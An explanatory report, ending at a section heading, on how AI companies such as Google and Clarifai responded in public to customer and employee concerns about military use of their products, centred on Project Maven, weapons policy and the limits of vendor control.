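# How AI Companies Respond in Public When Customers Raise Concerns About Weapons Use

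## Who raises the concern, and what a vendor can do about it

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) usually offer the same product, whether image recognition, cloud computing or access to a language model, to shops, hospitals, police forces and armies. Since 2017, users, buyers, employees and rights groups have asked these companies to keep their products out of weapons and police surveillance. The companies' public responses have ranged from blog posts to cancelled contracts. The main question in each case is whether a use of the product stopped or only the company's statements changed.

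A *vendor* is a company that sells or licenses an AI product. A *customer* is anyone who pays for or uses the product, from a student with a monthly subscription to a defence ministry, and one customer may object to what another does with it. A *weaponization concern* is the fear that a general-purpose product will help armed forces or police find, track, target or harm people. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Many weaponization concerns involve less autonomous systems, such as software that identifies vehicles in drone video for a human analyst.

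### One product, opposed buyers

Computer vision is software that detects and labels objects, people or faces in images and video. Developers train it on labelled pictures, and the method is the same whatever the pictures show. A model that sorts a shop's photographs into shoes and handbags needs little more than new examples to sort aerial footage into trucks and buildings. NPR reported in *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* that websites used image recognition from the start-up Clarifai to catch nudity, doctors used it to spot diseases, and the Pentagon hired the company for Project Maven, which applied computer vision to drone footage.

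A vendor that sells to both a website and a defence ministry has customers whose wishes conflict. The website may not want to do business with an arms supplier, and the ministry may not want a supplier that attaches conditions. Separate products would ease the conflict, but one model sold to many buyers costs less per buyer.

The vendor also has trouble knowing how its product is used. When it runs the model on its own servers, it can see which account sends requests, and often the requests themselves. Once it hands over a copy for a closed military network, it can no longer see any of this. The non-profit Future of Life Institute, in *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* (2018), argued that a company helping the military with a benign problem cannot ensure that the military will not later repurpose the program to kill. That argument holds in full for a copy on a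 closed network, but it is a little too strong as a general statement.

### Who objects

Paying users have the simplest option, which is to cancel. The vendor loses almost no revenue from one cancellation, so users have influence only in large numbers, and they usually learn of a military contract from the news. Business buyers have more influence because they negotiate terms, and a large one can ask for a written assurance before it renews. A city that buys police cameras is an unusual case because it is a customer that also answers to the people on film. Its council can end the contract by a public vote, and its purchasing records are often open to residents.

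Employees know things outsiders do not, and they can refuse the work, resign or talk to reporters. Investors can question management and file shareholder resolutions, though in the United States these are mostly advisory. Rights groups have no contract to cancel, so they rely on research, publicity and lawsuits, and on persuading users, buyers, employees and investors.

In many of the famous cases, employees or campaigners spoke first, and customers followed or stayed out of it. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, and hundreds of academics then wrote in their support. Each case history below includes who spoke first.

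### What a vendor can answer

A vendor can respond in nine ways, which differ in how much the vendor must know about the customer and how much control it must keep over the product.

The easiest response is to deny the use or say nothing. A vendor can stay silent without knowing anything about the use, but to deny it truthfully, the vendor must know what the buyer does with the product and every route by which the product reaches the buyer, including through resellers and subcontractors.

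A vendor can instead defend the sale. It can argue that the product is general and the buyer is responsible for its use, which amounts to admitting that the vendor has no control over that use. It can also argue that better software saves lives. Clarifai's chief executive, Matt Zeiler, told NPR that the company's technology would protect American soldiers and reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate. A vendor could support that factual claim only with error rates from the field, which the military holds and seldom releases.

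Published principles need someone inside the company who has the authority to refuse a profitable deal because of them and who learns the intended use before anyone signs. A review board, a committee that examines sensitive deals, needs the same authority, because if it can only advise, the people who want the sale still make the decision. It must also learn the intended use before anyone signs, and if the contract is secret, some members must hold security clearances.

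A *moratorium*, or pause in sales to a class of customers, works if the vendor can tell who its buyers are, which is easy when it sells directly and hard when it sells through resellers. If the pause covers only new sales, existing customers can keep using the software. Letting a contract lapse is easier, since the vendor only has to decline to renew it. However, the customer can keep using the software until the contract ends, and may keep whatever the vendor has already delivered.

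Written limits in a contract go further. A *red line* is a use that the vendor says it will not permit under any contract. To enforce one, the vendor needs the customer's signature and a way to detect breaches, such as usage logs or a right of audit. On a classified network, only the customer may have the logs. The American government now also opposes such limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon on 9 January 2026 to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. An *"any lawful use" clause* lets the government use a product for anything the law allows, whatever the vendor's own policy.

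A vendor that refuses can lose the contract and also be shut out of defence work through a *supply chain risk designation*, a government finding that its product endangers national security. Hegseth ordered one for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on 27 February 2026, as Human Rights Watch recounted in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

Cutting off an account demands the most of a vendor, which must host the product or have some technical means of disabling it, recognise the real customer behind the account, and have evidence good enough to act on. For American national security work, this option may be disappearing. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump directed agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends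 on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with this policy, though it allows waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), read this as covering AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is narrower, since one refusal is hardly a pattern, but a vendor's lawyers would have to plan for the broad reading.

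Finally, the vendor can rewrite its rules to permit the use. Most AI companies publish an *acceptable use policy*, also called a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. A company can change this policy without knowing anything about its customers or having any control over the product. The change brings the policy into line with the company's business while leaving the business as it was.

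### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every vendor's answer: whether a named use stopped or never started, whether that lasted, whether another vendor supplied the same thing, and whether an outsider can check.

The word "named" matters in the opening question because a promise that a product will never cause harm identifies no use, so nobody can tell whether a use has stopped. It is harder to show that a use never began because of the vendor's answer than to show that one ended, since someone has to show that a sale was really in prospect. A *deployment change* occurs when a use stops, shrinks or fails to begin because of the vendor's answer. A *reputational response* changes what the vendor says or how people see it, with no deployment change that anyone can show. This second label is based on the available evidence, and a vendor may have turned down deals that never became public.

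How long a company's response lasts matters because companies reverse themselves, often more quietly than they made the original announcement. Whether the people affected notice any difference depends on *substitution*, where another vendor supplies the same capability after the first withdraws. The public can check what a company says against purchasing records, court filings and council minutes, but for a classified contract it usually has only the word of the two parties.

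When a vendor stops selling to police, use of its product can fall much more than use of the technology overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 police forces use face search software and one vendor supplies 400 of them. On 1 January it stops selling and switches off all 400 accounts. Over the next six months, 340 of those forces sign up with rivals and the other 60 give up face search. The vendor can truthfully announce that police use of its product has fallen from 400 forces to none, but police use of face search has fallen only 6%, from 1,000 forces to 940. In general, the percentage fall in overall use is the vendor's market share multiplied by the fraction of its customers who do not switch, here 40% × 0.15.

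The loss also depends on how the vendor leaves. In the first year, the 340 forces that switched each lost six months of use and the other 60 lost twelve, a total of 2,760 out of a possible 12,000 force-months, or 23%. If the vendor had given six months' notice, the 340 could have switched with no gap, and the first-year loss would have been 360 force-months, or 3%. From the second year on, the loss is 6% in both cases.

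These figures depend on how many forces can switch to a rival. If only a quarter of the 400 forces could find a usable replacement, 300 would go without and use would fall by 30%. Outsiders would see the vendor's press release but might never see the 340 new contracts. None of this settles whether the vendor was right to leave. If rivals supply the tool instead, that weakens a vendor's claim that its withdrawal protects the public, but it does not answer the objection of an employee who refuses to take part in building a tool for the police.

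### The American rule on autonomous weapons

Vendors can also offer reassurance by pointing to the military's own rules. The main one in the United States is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes the definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives "fire and forget" homing munitions as an example.

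Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment restarts the process. Some systems do not need this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and human-supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles.

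The directive's exclusions matter as much to an AI vendor as its rule. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Software that labels video from an unarmed drone therefore appears to fall outside it, even if the labels end up guiding a strike. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS has argued for treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the policy leaves out the CIA, law enforcement and border control.

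Critics mainly object to the word "appropriate" because it sets no minimum level of human judgment. A person who approves each strike exercises judgment, but arguably so does a commander who releases a weapon over a chosen area for two hours and lets it pick its targets. The directive requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", which easily allows the second case. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity of the 2012 text. There is a case for loose wording, since a missile defence battery with seconds to react cannot give an operator as much time as a planned air strike allows. But a standard loose enough to cover both makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether a weapon complies.

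The wording was deliberate. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had not changed since 2012 and had been central to the American position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. In September 2025, forty-two states asked for "meaningful human control" instead, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. "Meaningful" is hardly more exact than "appropriate", but control is a stricter requirement than judgment, because a commander can exercise judgment before launch and have no control afterwards.

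Outsiders also cannot easily see how the rule is applied. In October 2023, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was unwilling to discuss its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

The rule became unsettled in 2026. Human Rights Watch said a January 2026 Pentagon AI memo had "apparently removed" the human judgment requirement. In a June memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September. Twenty days later, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review as a current requirement.

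In Congress, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require that operators be able to intervene in or shut down weapons, and that weapons keep records of how they selected targets, the Arms Control Association reported. But NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, found that the bill did not spell out what human judgment would look like. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), was still urging Congress to put guardrails in the bill. A vendor that bases its assurances on Pentagon policy is therefore relying on a text that the Pentagon can rewrite every year.

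## Google and Project Maven, 2017 to 2018

Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017 because military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work gave the team the narrow first task of applying computer vision to drone video and alerting analysts to objects it detected, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State. Google joined in September 2017 and, after protests by its staff, had promised to leave by June 2018.

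### From drone video to a strike

People first marked objects in old footage to train a model, which then labelled the cars, buildings, people and other objects it recognised in new video. An analyst checked the labels and reported what mattered, and commanders read those reports alongside other intelligence. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, told a conference in 2017 that the software would start with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He added that AI would not select targets in combat any time soon.

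The labels can contribute to targeting even when a person reviews every one. Analysts look where the labels are, so they examine a vehicle that the model marks wrongly and may overlook one that it misses. A confirmed label can also lead the military to follow the vehicle, work out who uses it and then strike. In April 2018, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, read the public documents this way and expected missile strikes to follow in some cases. According to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), the Pentagon had already announced that analysts used Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State about six months after the project began.

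### The contract and Google's first defence

Google worked on Project Maven under an 18-month contract as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, an arrangement that kept Google's name out of public view. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) covers internal emails about the secrecy. Aileen Black of the defence sales team wrote that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Fei-Fei Li, head scientist at Google Cloud, called the subject "red meat to the media". Black thought the news would get out anyway and wanted Google to announce it on its own terms. Google announced nothing, and in March 2018 Gizmodo broke the story in Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*.

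Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Black's emails put the deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google. Black also expected spending to be "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept took that as Google's future revenue, but it could at least as plausibly mean the Pentagon's budget for the entire programme. In February 2020 the Pentagon asked Congress for $250.1 million for Maven for fiscal 2021, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2020). On either reading, Greene's figure was too low. The sales team also valued the contract for what it might lead to. Black called the faster security certification that came with it "priceless" and linked the project to a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

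Google's spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was supplying "open source TensorFlow APIs" for recognising objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". TensorFlow is Google's free toolkit for building machine-learning models, so the spokesperson was in effect saying that the Pentagon was using something anyone could download. If Google had supplied nothing else, its departure would have made little difference, because the military could have kept using the toolkit, as Gizmodo (2018) noted.

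But Google's engineers were also working with the military to improve the product, including the user interface, and the general in charge of Maven met 50 members of the team in October 2017. Managers had also pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool for surveilling an entire city, which would let a user click on a building and see everything associated with it, Quartz reported from emails that Gizmodo had obtained.

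"Non-offensive" is harder to judge. The word fits if one considers only the software's task, which is labeling pictures, but not if one also considers how the military uses the labels. Whether Google's own software ever contributed to a strike is a separate question. Under the leaked schedule, Air Force analysts were to begin testing Google's tools in June 2018, so the strikes of late 2017 probably relied on other suppliers' software.

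### The objections

Many employees learned of the project through an internal mailing list in late February 2018. By early April more than 3,000 had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and to publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). They answered the objection that Microsoft and Amazon did military work by writing that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018). They also feared commercial harm, writing that the contract would "irreparably damage Google’s brand and its ability to compete for talent" (quoted by Hsu in *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*).

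Google suggested that the protest rested partly on poor information. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, a spokesman said that most of the signatures came before the company had a chance to explain the project. Greene then explained it at a company meeting and in a series of debates that included opponents, but the number of signatures still passed 4,000.

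About a dozen employees resigned that spring, in the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. According to Gizmodo, some objected to any use of machine learning in drone warfare, and others said executives had become less open and less interested in listening. One employee complained that Google had promised staff an update on its ethics policy within a few weeks, but that progress seemed to have stalled.

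Paying customers of Google Cloud hardly appear in accounts of the dispute. The nearest thing to a complaint on behalf of users came from academics, through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. More than 90 had signed its open letter when it was released in May, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and more than 700 by 1 June. The signatories worried that Google might combine its data on people's everyday lives with military surveillance data and use both for targeted killing. They gave no evidence that Google had shared such data, and asked it to promise that it never would. Analysts still reviewed the results from Maven's tools, but the signatories predicted that the tools were "poised to become a basis for automated target recognition", as quoted by the Business and Human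 Rights Resource Centre. Lucy Suchman, who co-wrote the letter, told the Future of Life Institute that the project would deepen the drone programme's reliance on profiling and guilt by association.

EFF set out the questions any company should settle before accepting such work, rather than asking Google to withdraw. One was whether an independent ethics board could veto parts of the programme and tell the public about them. EFF feared that Google's review of Maven had been inadequate.

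### Google's two answers in June 2018

On 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) summarised a Gizmodo report in which people at the meeting said Greene had described the backlash as bad for the company. The signatories had asked Google to end the contract immediately, but it chose to continue the work for nine more months. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google also made no promise to turn down other military AI contracts. Google was still pursuing the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, the large cloud deal that Black had linked to Maven.

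Six days later, Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed seven general aims and four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy.

- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Google would still go ahead if it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks".
- Weapons, and "other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause" injury to people or "directly facilitate" it.
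- AI that collects or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
- AI with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. These were examples, so they did not limit the military work Google could accept.

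Read literally, these rules probably would not have excluded Maven. Software that labels vehicles for an analyst is not a weapon, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how much weight one gives to the analyst's role. Google had spent three months calling the project non-offensive, so by its own account the contract broke none of the rules. The limit on surveillance comes closer to excluding the project, especially the city-wide tool that managers had pitched. But Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Google never specified which international norms it meant, and found "principal purpose" equally unclear. The staff had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", but Google banned only weapons and tools close to weapons, and it would decide for itself which tools were too close.

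Outside researchers welcomed the decision to leave, for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Hsu that Google would be making a serious mistake if it took military contracts. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, did not oppose all military AI. He argued that if states banned autonomous weapons by treaty, Google's researchers could work on defence without worrying that the AI would be used to kill people.

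### Maven without Google

As the contract ran out in March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that an unnamed technology company would take over the work, The Intercept (2019) reported. The company would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, using "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI", and Walker said the arrangement had passed Google's internal ethics review. The distinction follows from the AI Principles, under which Google weighed whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building custom ones. The arrangement also let Google keep supplying computing power to the project its staff had asked it to leave.

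The Intercept (2019) linked Maven to Anduril, a defence start-up, later that month. Palantir, which sells software for combining and analysing data, stepped in shortly after Google left and has been Maven's main industry partner ever since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In February 2019, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) described expanding Maven rapidly beyond imagery and moving its algorithms onto the sensor platform, which for drone video means the drone.

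Palantir's Maven Smart System, now the best-known part of the project, goes beyond labeling video by combining satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. A computer-vision model marks possible targets with yellow boxes. In the same system, the user can select a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff once did this across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

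In the system CSIS describes, a person still validates the label and orders the strike, but the step between the two has become very short. The academics were right about automated target recognition, which CSIS lists among Maven's activities. They also feared that the tools would become a basis for autonomous weapons, but this has not happened in that system.

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the military's regional and functional headquarters (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the system had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the contract ceiling above $1 billion. It grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a senior official said (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven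 Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves, after earlier limiting it to selected units on one classified network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Staff now also use it for logistics and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

The war with Iran drove much of this growth. Stanley told a conference that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure does not show how many of the targets the software found or how many of its labels were wrong. CSIS holds that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its productivity figures measure speed and staffing, not mistakes. In one series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in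 the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A program of record has its own budget line, which makes it much harder to abandon than a pilot. The part of Maven that analyses imagery already had that status, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026).

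### Did the protest change anything?

Supporters of the protest say that it ended a real contract. The Next Web, for instance, credits the staff with forcing Google to publish the principles and let the contract expire. Judged by whether a named use stopped, they are largely right. Google's image-recognition work for Maven ended in March 2019 because of the protest, as Greene gave the backlash as a reason. This counts as a deployment change, though Google left cloud servers available to its successor.

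Sceptics reply that the Pentagon lost one supplier and little time, and the evidence supports them on how easily it could replace Google. Black had described the bidding as a race "among AI heavyweights". Amazon already had some Maven work, and Clarifai was also on the project. More than 300 people from industry and universities came to a Maven event in October 2017, according to Air University, so the Pentagon had plenty of candidates. Google also gave nine months' notice and helped with the transition.

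Maven's present size, which sceptics usually cite, is weak evidence that Google's exit lost the Pentagon little time, because a programme could lose a year in 2019 and still have 100,000 users in 2026. Showing how much the exit set the Pentagon back would require accuracy figures or delivery dates from before and after the handover.

Google's withdrawal from Maven lasted longer than the weapons pledge that came with it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that the withdrawal made the company wary of defence work for some years. But in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks. Managers also drew a lesson from 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal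 social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The Pentagon would not name Maven's contractors, and most of what the public learned about Google's role, including the price and the terms of the handover, came from leaks. In March 2019, The Intercept was still using records requests to try to find out which 38 classes of object the software looked for and whether Google's work had really not been meant for lethal use.

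## Clarifai, 2017 to 2026

Clarifai, a New York image-recognition start-up founded by Matt Zeiler in 2013, worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon project that Google gave up. Clarifai had much more to lose than Google by leaving. In 2017 a few customers supplied most of its revenue and sales were slow, according to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*. Maven was much larger than any of its commercial deals. Clarifai kept the contract, defended it in public and looked for more.

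### The early decision against military work

Some years before Maven, Clarifai's staff discussed whether to work with pornography companies or the military. Three people who knew of the conversation told Bloomberg that the company decided to avoid both. Zeiler agreed that such discussions took place but said he had never ruled out military work. In December 2018 Clarifai was still turning pornography companies away. If the three people are right, the company kept refusing pornography companies, which cost it little, but stopped refusing military work when a large contract arrived. Some workers resented that nobody had reopened the discussion with them. The decision was internal, so customers had no say either.

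The Defense Department hired Clarifai in the summer of 2017. Amy Liu, a former employee who worked on Maven, later said the contract was worth $7 million over six months, and Clarifai declined to comment on its size. About ten people did the work. Zeiler offered them financial incentives and warned that they might have to work through holidays.

The Clarifai employees on the project worked in a room with covered glass doors. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the team that gathered and labelled the company's training pictures, told the journalist Julia Angwin (2021) that the room had surveillance cameras in the ceiling and that the people inside had monitoring software on their laptops and stopped coming to lunch. The rest of the staff knew only that the work was for a lucrative government contract. Eventually they learned the name Project Maven, found its website and saw that it involved drone photography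 of the Middle East.

Zeiler told NPR that the contract required secrecy and that he had briefed everyone on the project before they wrote any code. One person who worked on it told NPR that many in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for. Three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler at first did not fully explain the project to the people working on it. They said this had not happened with any other contract. The accounts are easier to reconcile if his briefing covered what the software would do but not how the military would use the results.

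### The blog post of June 2018

On 12 June 2018 Wired reported that Liu was suing Clarifai. According to SC Magazine's *AI startup Clarifai hacked by Russian operatives during Pentagon Maven project*, she alleged that Russian operatives had hacked the company while it worked on Maven, and that it fired her when she asked it to report the incident. Zeiler, who had declined to confirm to Wired that Clarifai was on Maven, published Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018) the next day. The allegation about data security prompted his post and shaped much of what he wrote.

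He began by saying the purpose of the work was "to save the lives of soldiers and civilians alike". He gave no figures and did not explain how the software would save anyone. The post does not use the words "drone", "strike" or "weapon", so readers had to infer that better labels might lead to fewer wrong targets.

O'Sullivan called that a "faith-based argument". She told Angwin that she had never seen evidence that computers judge human qualities better than people do, and that nobody can read intent from a person's outward appearance. In NBC's *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*, she wrote that whenever her team fixed one mistake by adding photographs, an unexpected new one appeared, and that changes in camera angle, light or weather could throw a model off. She also argued that any gain in accuracy has to be weighed against scale, because a military could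 send a thousand drones where it once sent one. A system that halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes produces 50% more wrong strikes. Another critic of Maven, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland with serious ethical concerns about the project, conceded to NPR that computer vision could be more accurate than people. Neither Zeiler nor O'Sullivan offered results from the field.

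Zeiler next argued that the Pentagon was using the same widely available version of Clarifai's technology that any developer or business could buy. Google had said much the same about its free software toolkit. Zeiler's claim fits poorly with a closed room and special incentives, and with his next sentence, where he mentioned "capabilities developed here". It may still be accurate, if the team used the standard product to train new models on drone footage. But it gave no reassurance to customers who disliked military work, because it meant they had no separate civilian product to choose.

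Zeiler wrote that Clarifai had "broadly disclosed" the project to the company as "a government initiative", that everyone working on it knew the nature of the work, and that two employees who no longer wanted to take part had moved to other projects. Former employees disputed how much he had told them, though apparently not the two transfers. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since someone who hears "government initiative" may not think of the military. Two people out of about ten is a sizeable share, and at least two others left the company because they feared that military work would take it over. A right to transfer lets employees avoid work they object to, but other people continue that work.

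Zeiler gave the most space to the security allegations. He wrote that in autumn 2017 an untargeted bot got onto an isolated research server, and that an outside security firm found it had not accessed any data, algorithms or code. He said Clarifai had voluntarily told its customers after a full assessment and had notified "the relevant team" at the Defense Department. Liu's account differed. SC Magazine wrote that, according to an incident report obtained by Wired, Russian malware might have exposed code and customer data. Wired also reported that Clarifai did not immediately inform the Pentagon, according to Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018).

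The two accounts of the timing are compatible, because Zeiler gave no dates and said the notice came after the assessment. They conflict on whether the malware put data at risk, and Zeiler did not publish the security firm's findings with his post. Liu later settled, so neither account was tested at trial. She said the settlement forbade interviews.

While reassuring readers about security, Zeiler added that government customers "do not utilize Clarifai’s infrastructure". If the Pentagon ran the software on its own systems, a breach at Clarifai was less likely to expose military data, but Clarifai also could not see how the Pentagon used the software.

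Customers therefore learned much about the safety of their data but very little about weapons. Zeiler did not describe what the software did for Maven or name any use he would refuse. He promised only to "continually evaluate our role in all projects". In the same post, he announced that he had hired a sales executive, Sean Alger, to win more government business and was opening a Washington office.

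Accounts of the dispute name no paying customer who objected. In December 2018, Clarifai still listed the furniture retailer West Elm, the travel site Trivago and the restaurant booking service OpenTable as customers. It named all three again, alongside the Defense Department, in a later company profile in Inknowvation's *Region Reduction*, an entry on a 2022 intelligence contract. These lists give no sign that customers left because of Maven, but they are weak evidence because vendors write them to impress buyers.

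### Neural Net One and the ethics department

On 6 December 2018 Clarifai launched Neural Net One, a Washington subsidiary for government work only. In its press release, Clarifai (2018) called the possible uses "virtually unlimited" and gave examples such as finding missing children and disaster victims, detecting objects in satellite imagery and securing borders. Bloomberg reported that Alger, who led the subsidiary, was happy to talk at length about disaster victims and climate change but vague about military uses.

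Zeiler told Bloomberg that staffing issues were one reason to set up a subsidiary that operated autonomously. The subsidiary, Neural Net One, was therefore partly an answer to the objectors, but it moved the work without reducing it. Its 11 people already made up more than a tenth of Clarifai's workforce. Zeiler described Maven as a tryout with the Defense Department and thought government contracting could grow faster than the commercial side. Alger cited an internal poll that he said showed staff approval of Maven, without giving numbers. He also saw an opportunity in protests elsewhere, saying that Google was one of his largest competitors and that his own chances could only improve if it wanted to leave a market.

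Zeiler also said that the company had spent several months developing an ethics department. There is no public sign that it ever had staff or stopped a sale. Clarifai (2021) announced that Jacqueline Tame, a former acting deputy director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had joined its Public Sector Advisory Council. The company said the appointment was meant to help it serve its government customers better.

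### O'Sullivan's letter and resignation

On 16 January 2019, about six weeks after Zeiler spoke of an ethics department, O'Sullivan sent him a letter, copying all staff. She asked whether he would tell employees who was buying the product and whether he would vet how buyers used it. "Do we care if this is used to hurt people?" she wrote. According to a profile by UNC Alumni, her university's alumni association, she also asked whether any private company could know that its object recognition for aerial photographs would never guide a drone that kills without a human decision. The answer was probably no, because government customers ran the software on their own systems.

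Her main request was that Zeiler sign the Future of Life Institute's pledge not to help create autonomous weapons. More than 3,100 people and 244 organisations had signed it by December. The pledge required less than Google's employees had demanded, and Clarifai could probably have signed it and kept working on Maven, because analysts reviewed the project's labels.

A week later Zeiler addressed a staff meeting. O'Sullivan told NPR he had said that the technology was likely to end up in weapons, "and autonomous weapons at that". She resigned the next day. In her 2019 essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work*, she described him as "totally willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to our government". Zeiler made a narrower statement to NPR, saying that Clarifai would not build missiles but that its technology would probably reach autonomous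 weapons through the Defense Department and other contractors. The two versions differ little in practice, because a vendor that expects a use and sells without conditions has accepted that use.

Zeiler argued that countries such as China were already using this kind of technology and that the United States had to step up. He said American soldiers should have the best tools for their mission. In the worst case, he said, the target might be a person, but often it would be a weapons cache with nobody near it or a bridge whose loss would slow an enemy. He expected controversies like the one over Maven to fade as people saw what the software could do. He asked Bloomberg's reporter whether a parent whose child had vanished from a grocery store would settle for the tools of the 1970s.

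Zeiler deserves some credit for not calling the work "non-offensive", as Google had. After January 2019, any customer who read the news could know where he stood. His point about China is also serious. O'Sullivan replied that an arms race would only spread autonomous weapons, and that states should ban them by treaty, as they have chemical and biological weapons. She later told Angwin that the United States was among the countries blocking such a treaty. That makes her alternative harder to achieve, but it also weakens the claim that America is only reacting to its rivals.

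The missing child example is a weaker argument. It shows that image recognition has good uses, which nobody at Clarifai disputed, but it doesn't settle whether the company should limit the harmful ones. Zeiler responded to that question in a 2019 New York Times article about face recognition, saying that people needed "some level of trust with tech companies like Clarifai". The article also reported where Clarifai had obtained some of its photographs.

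### The OkCupid photographs

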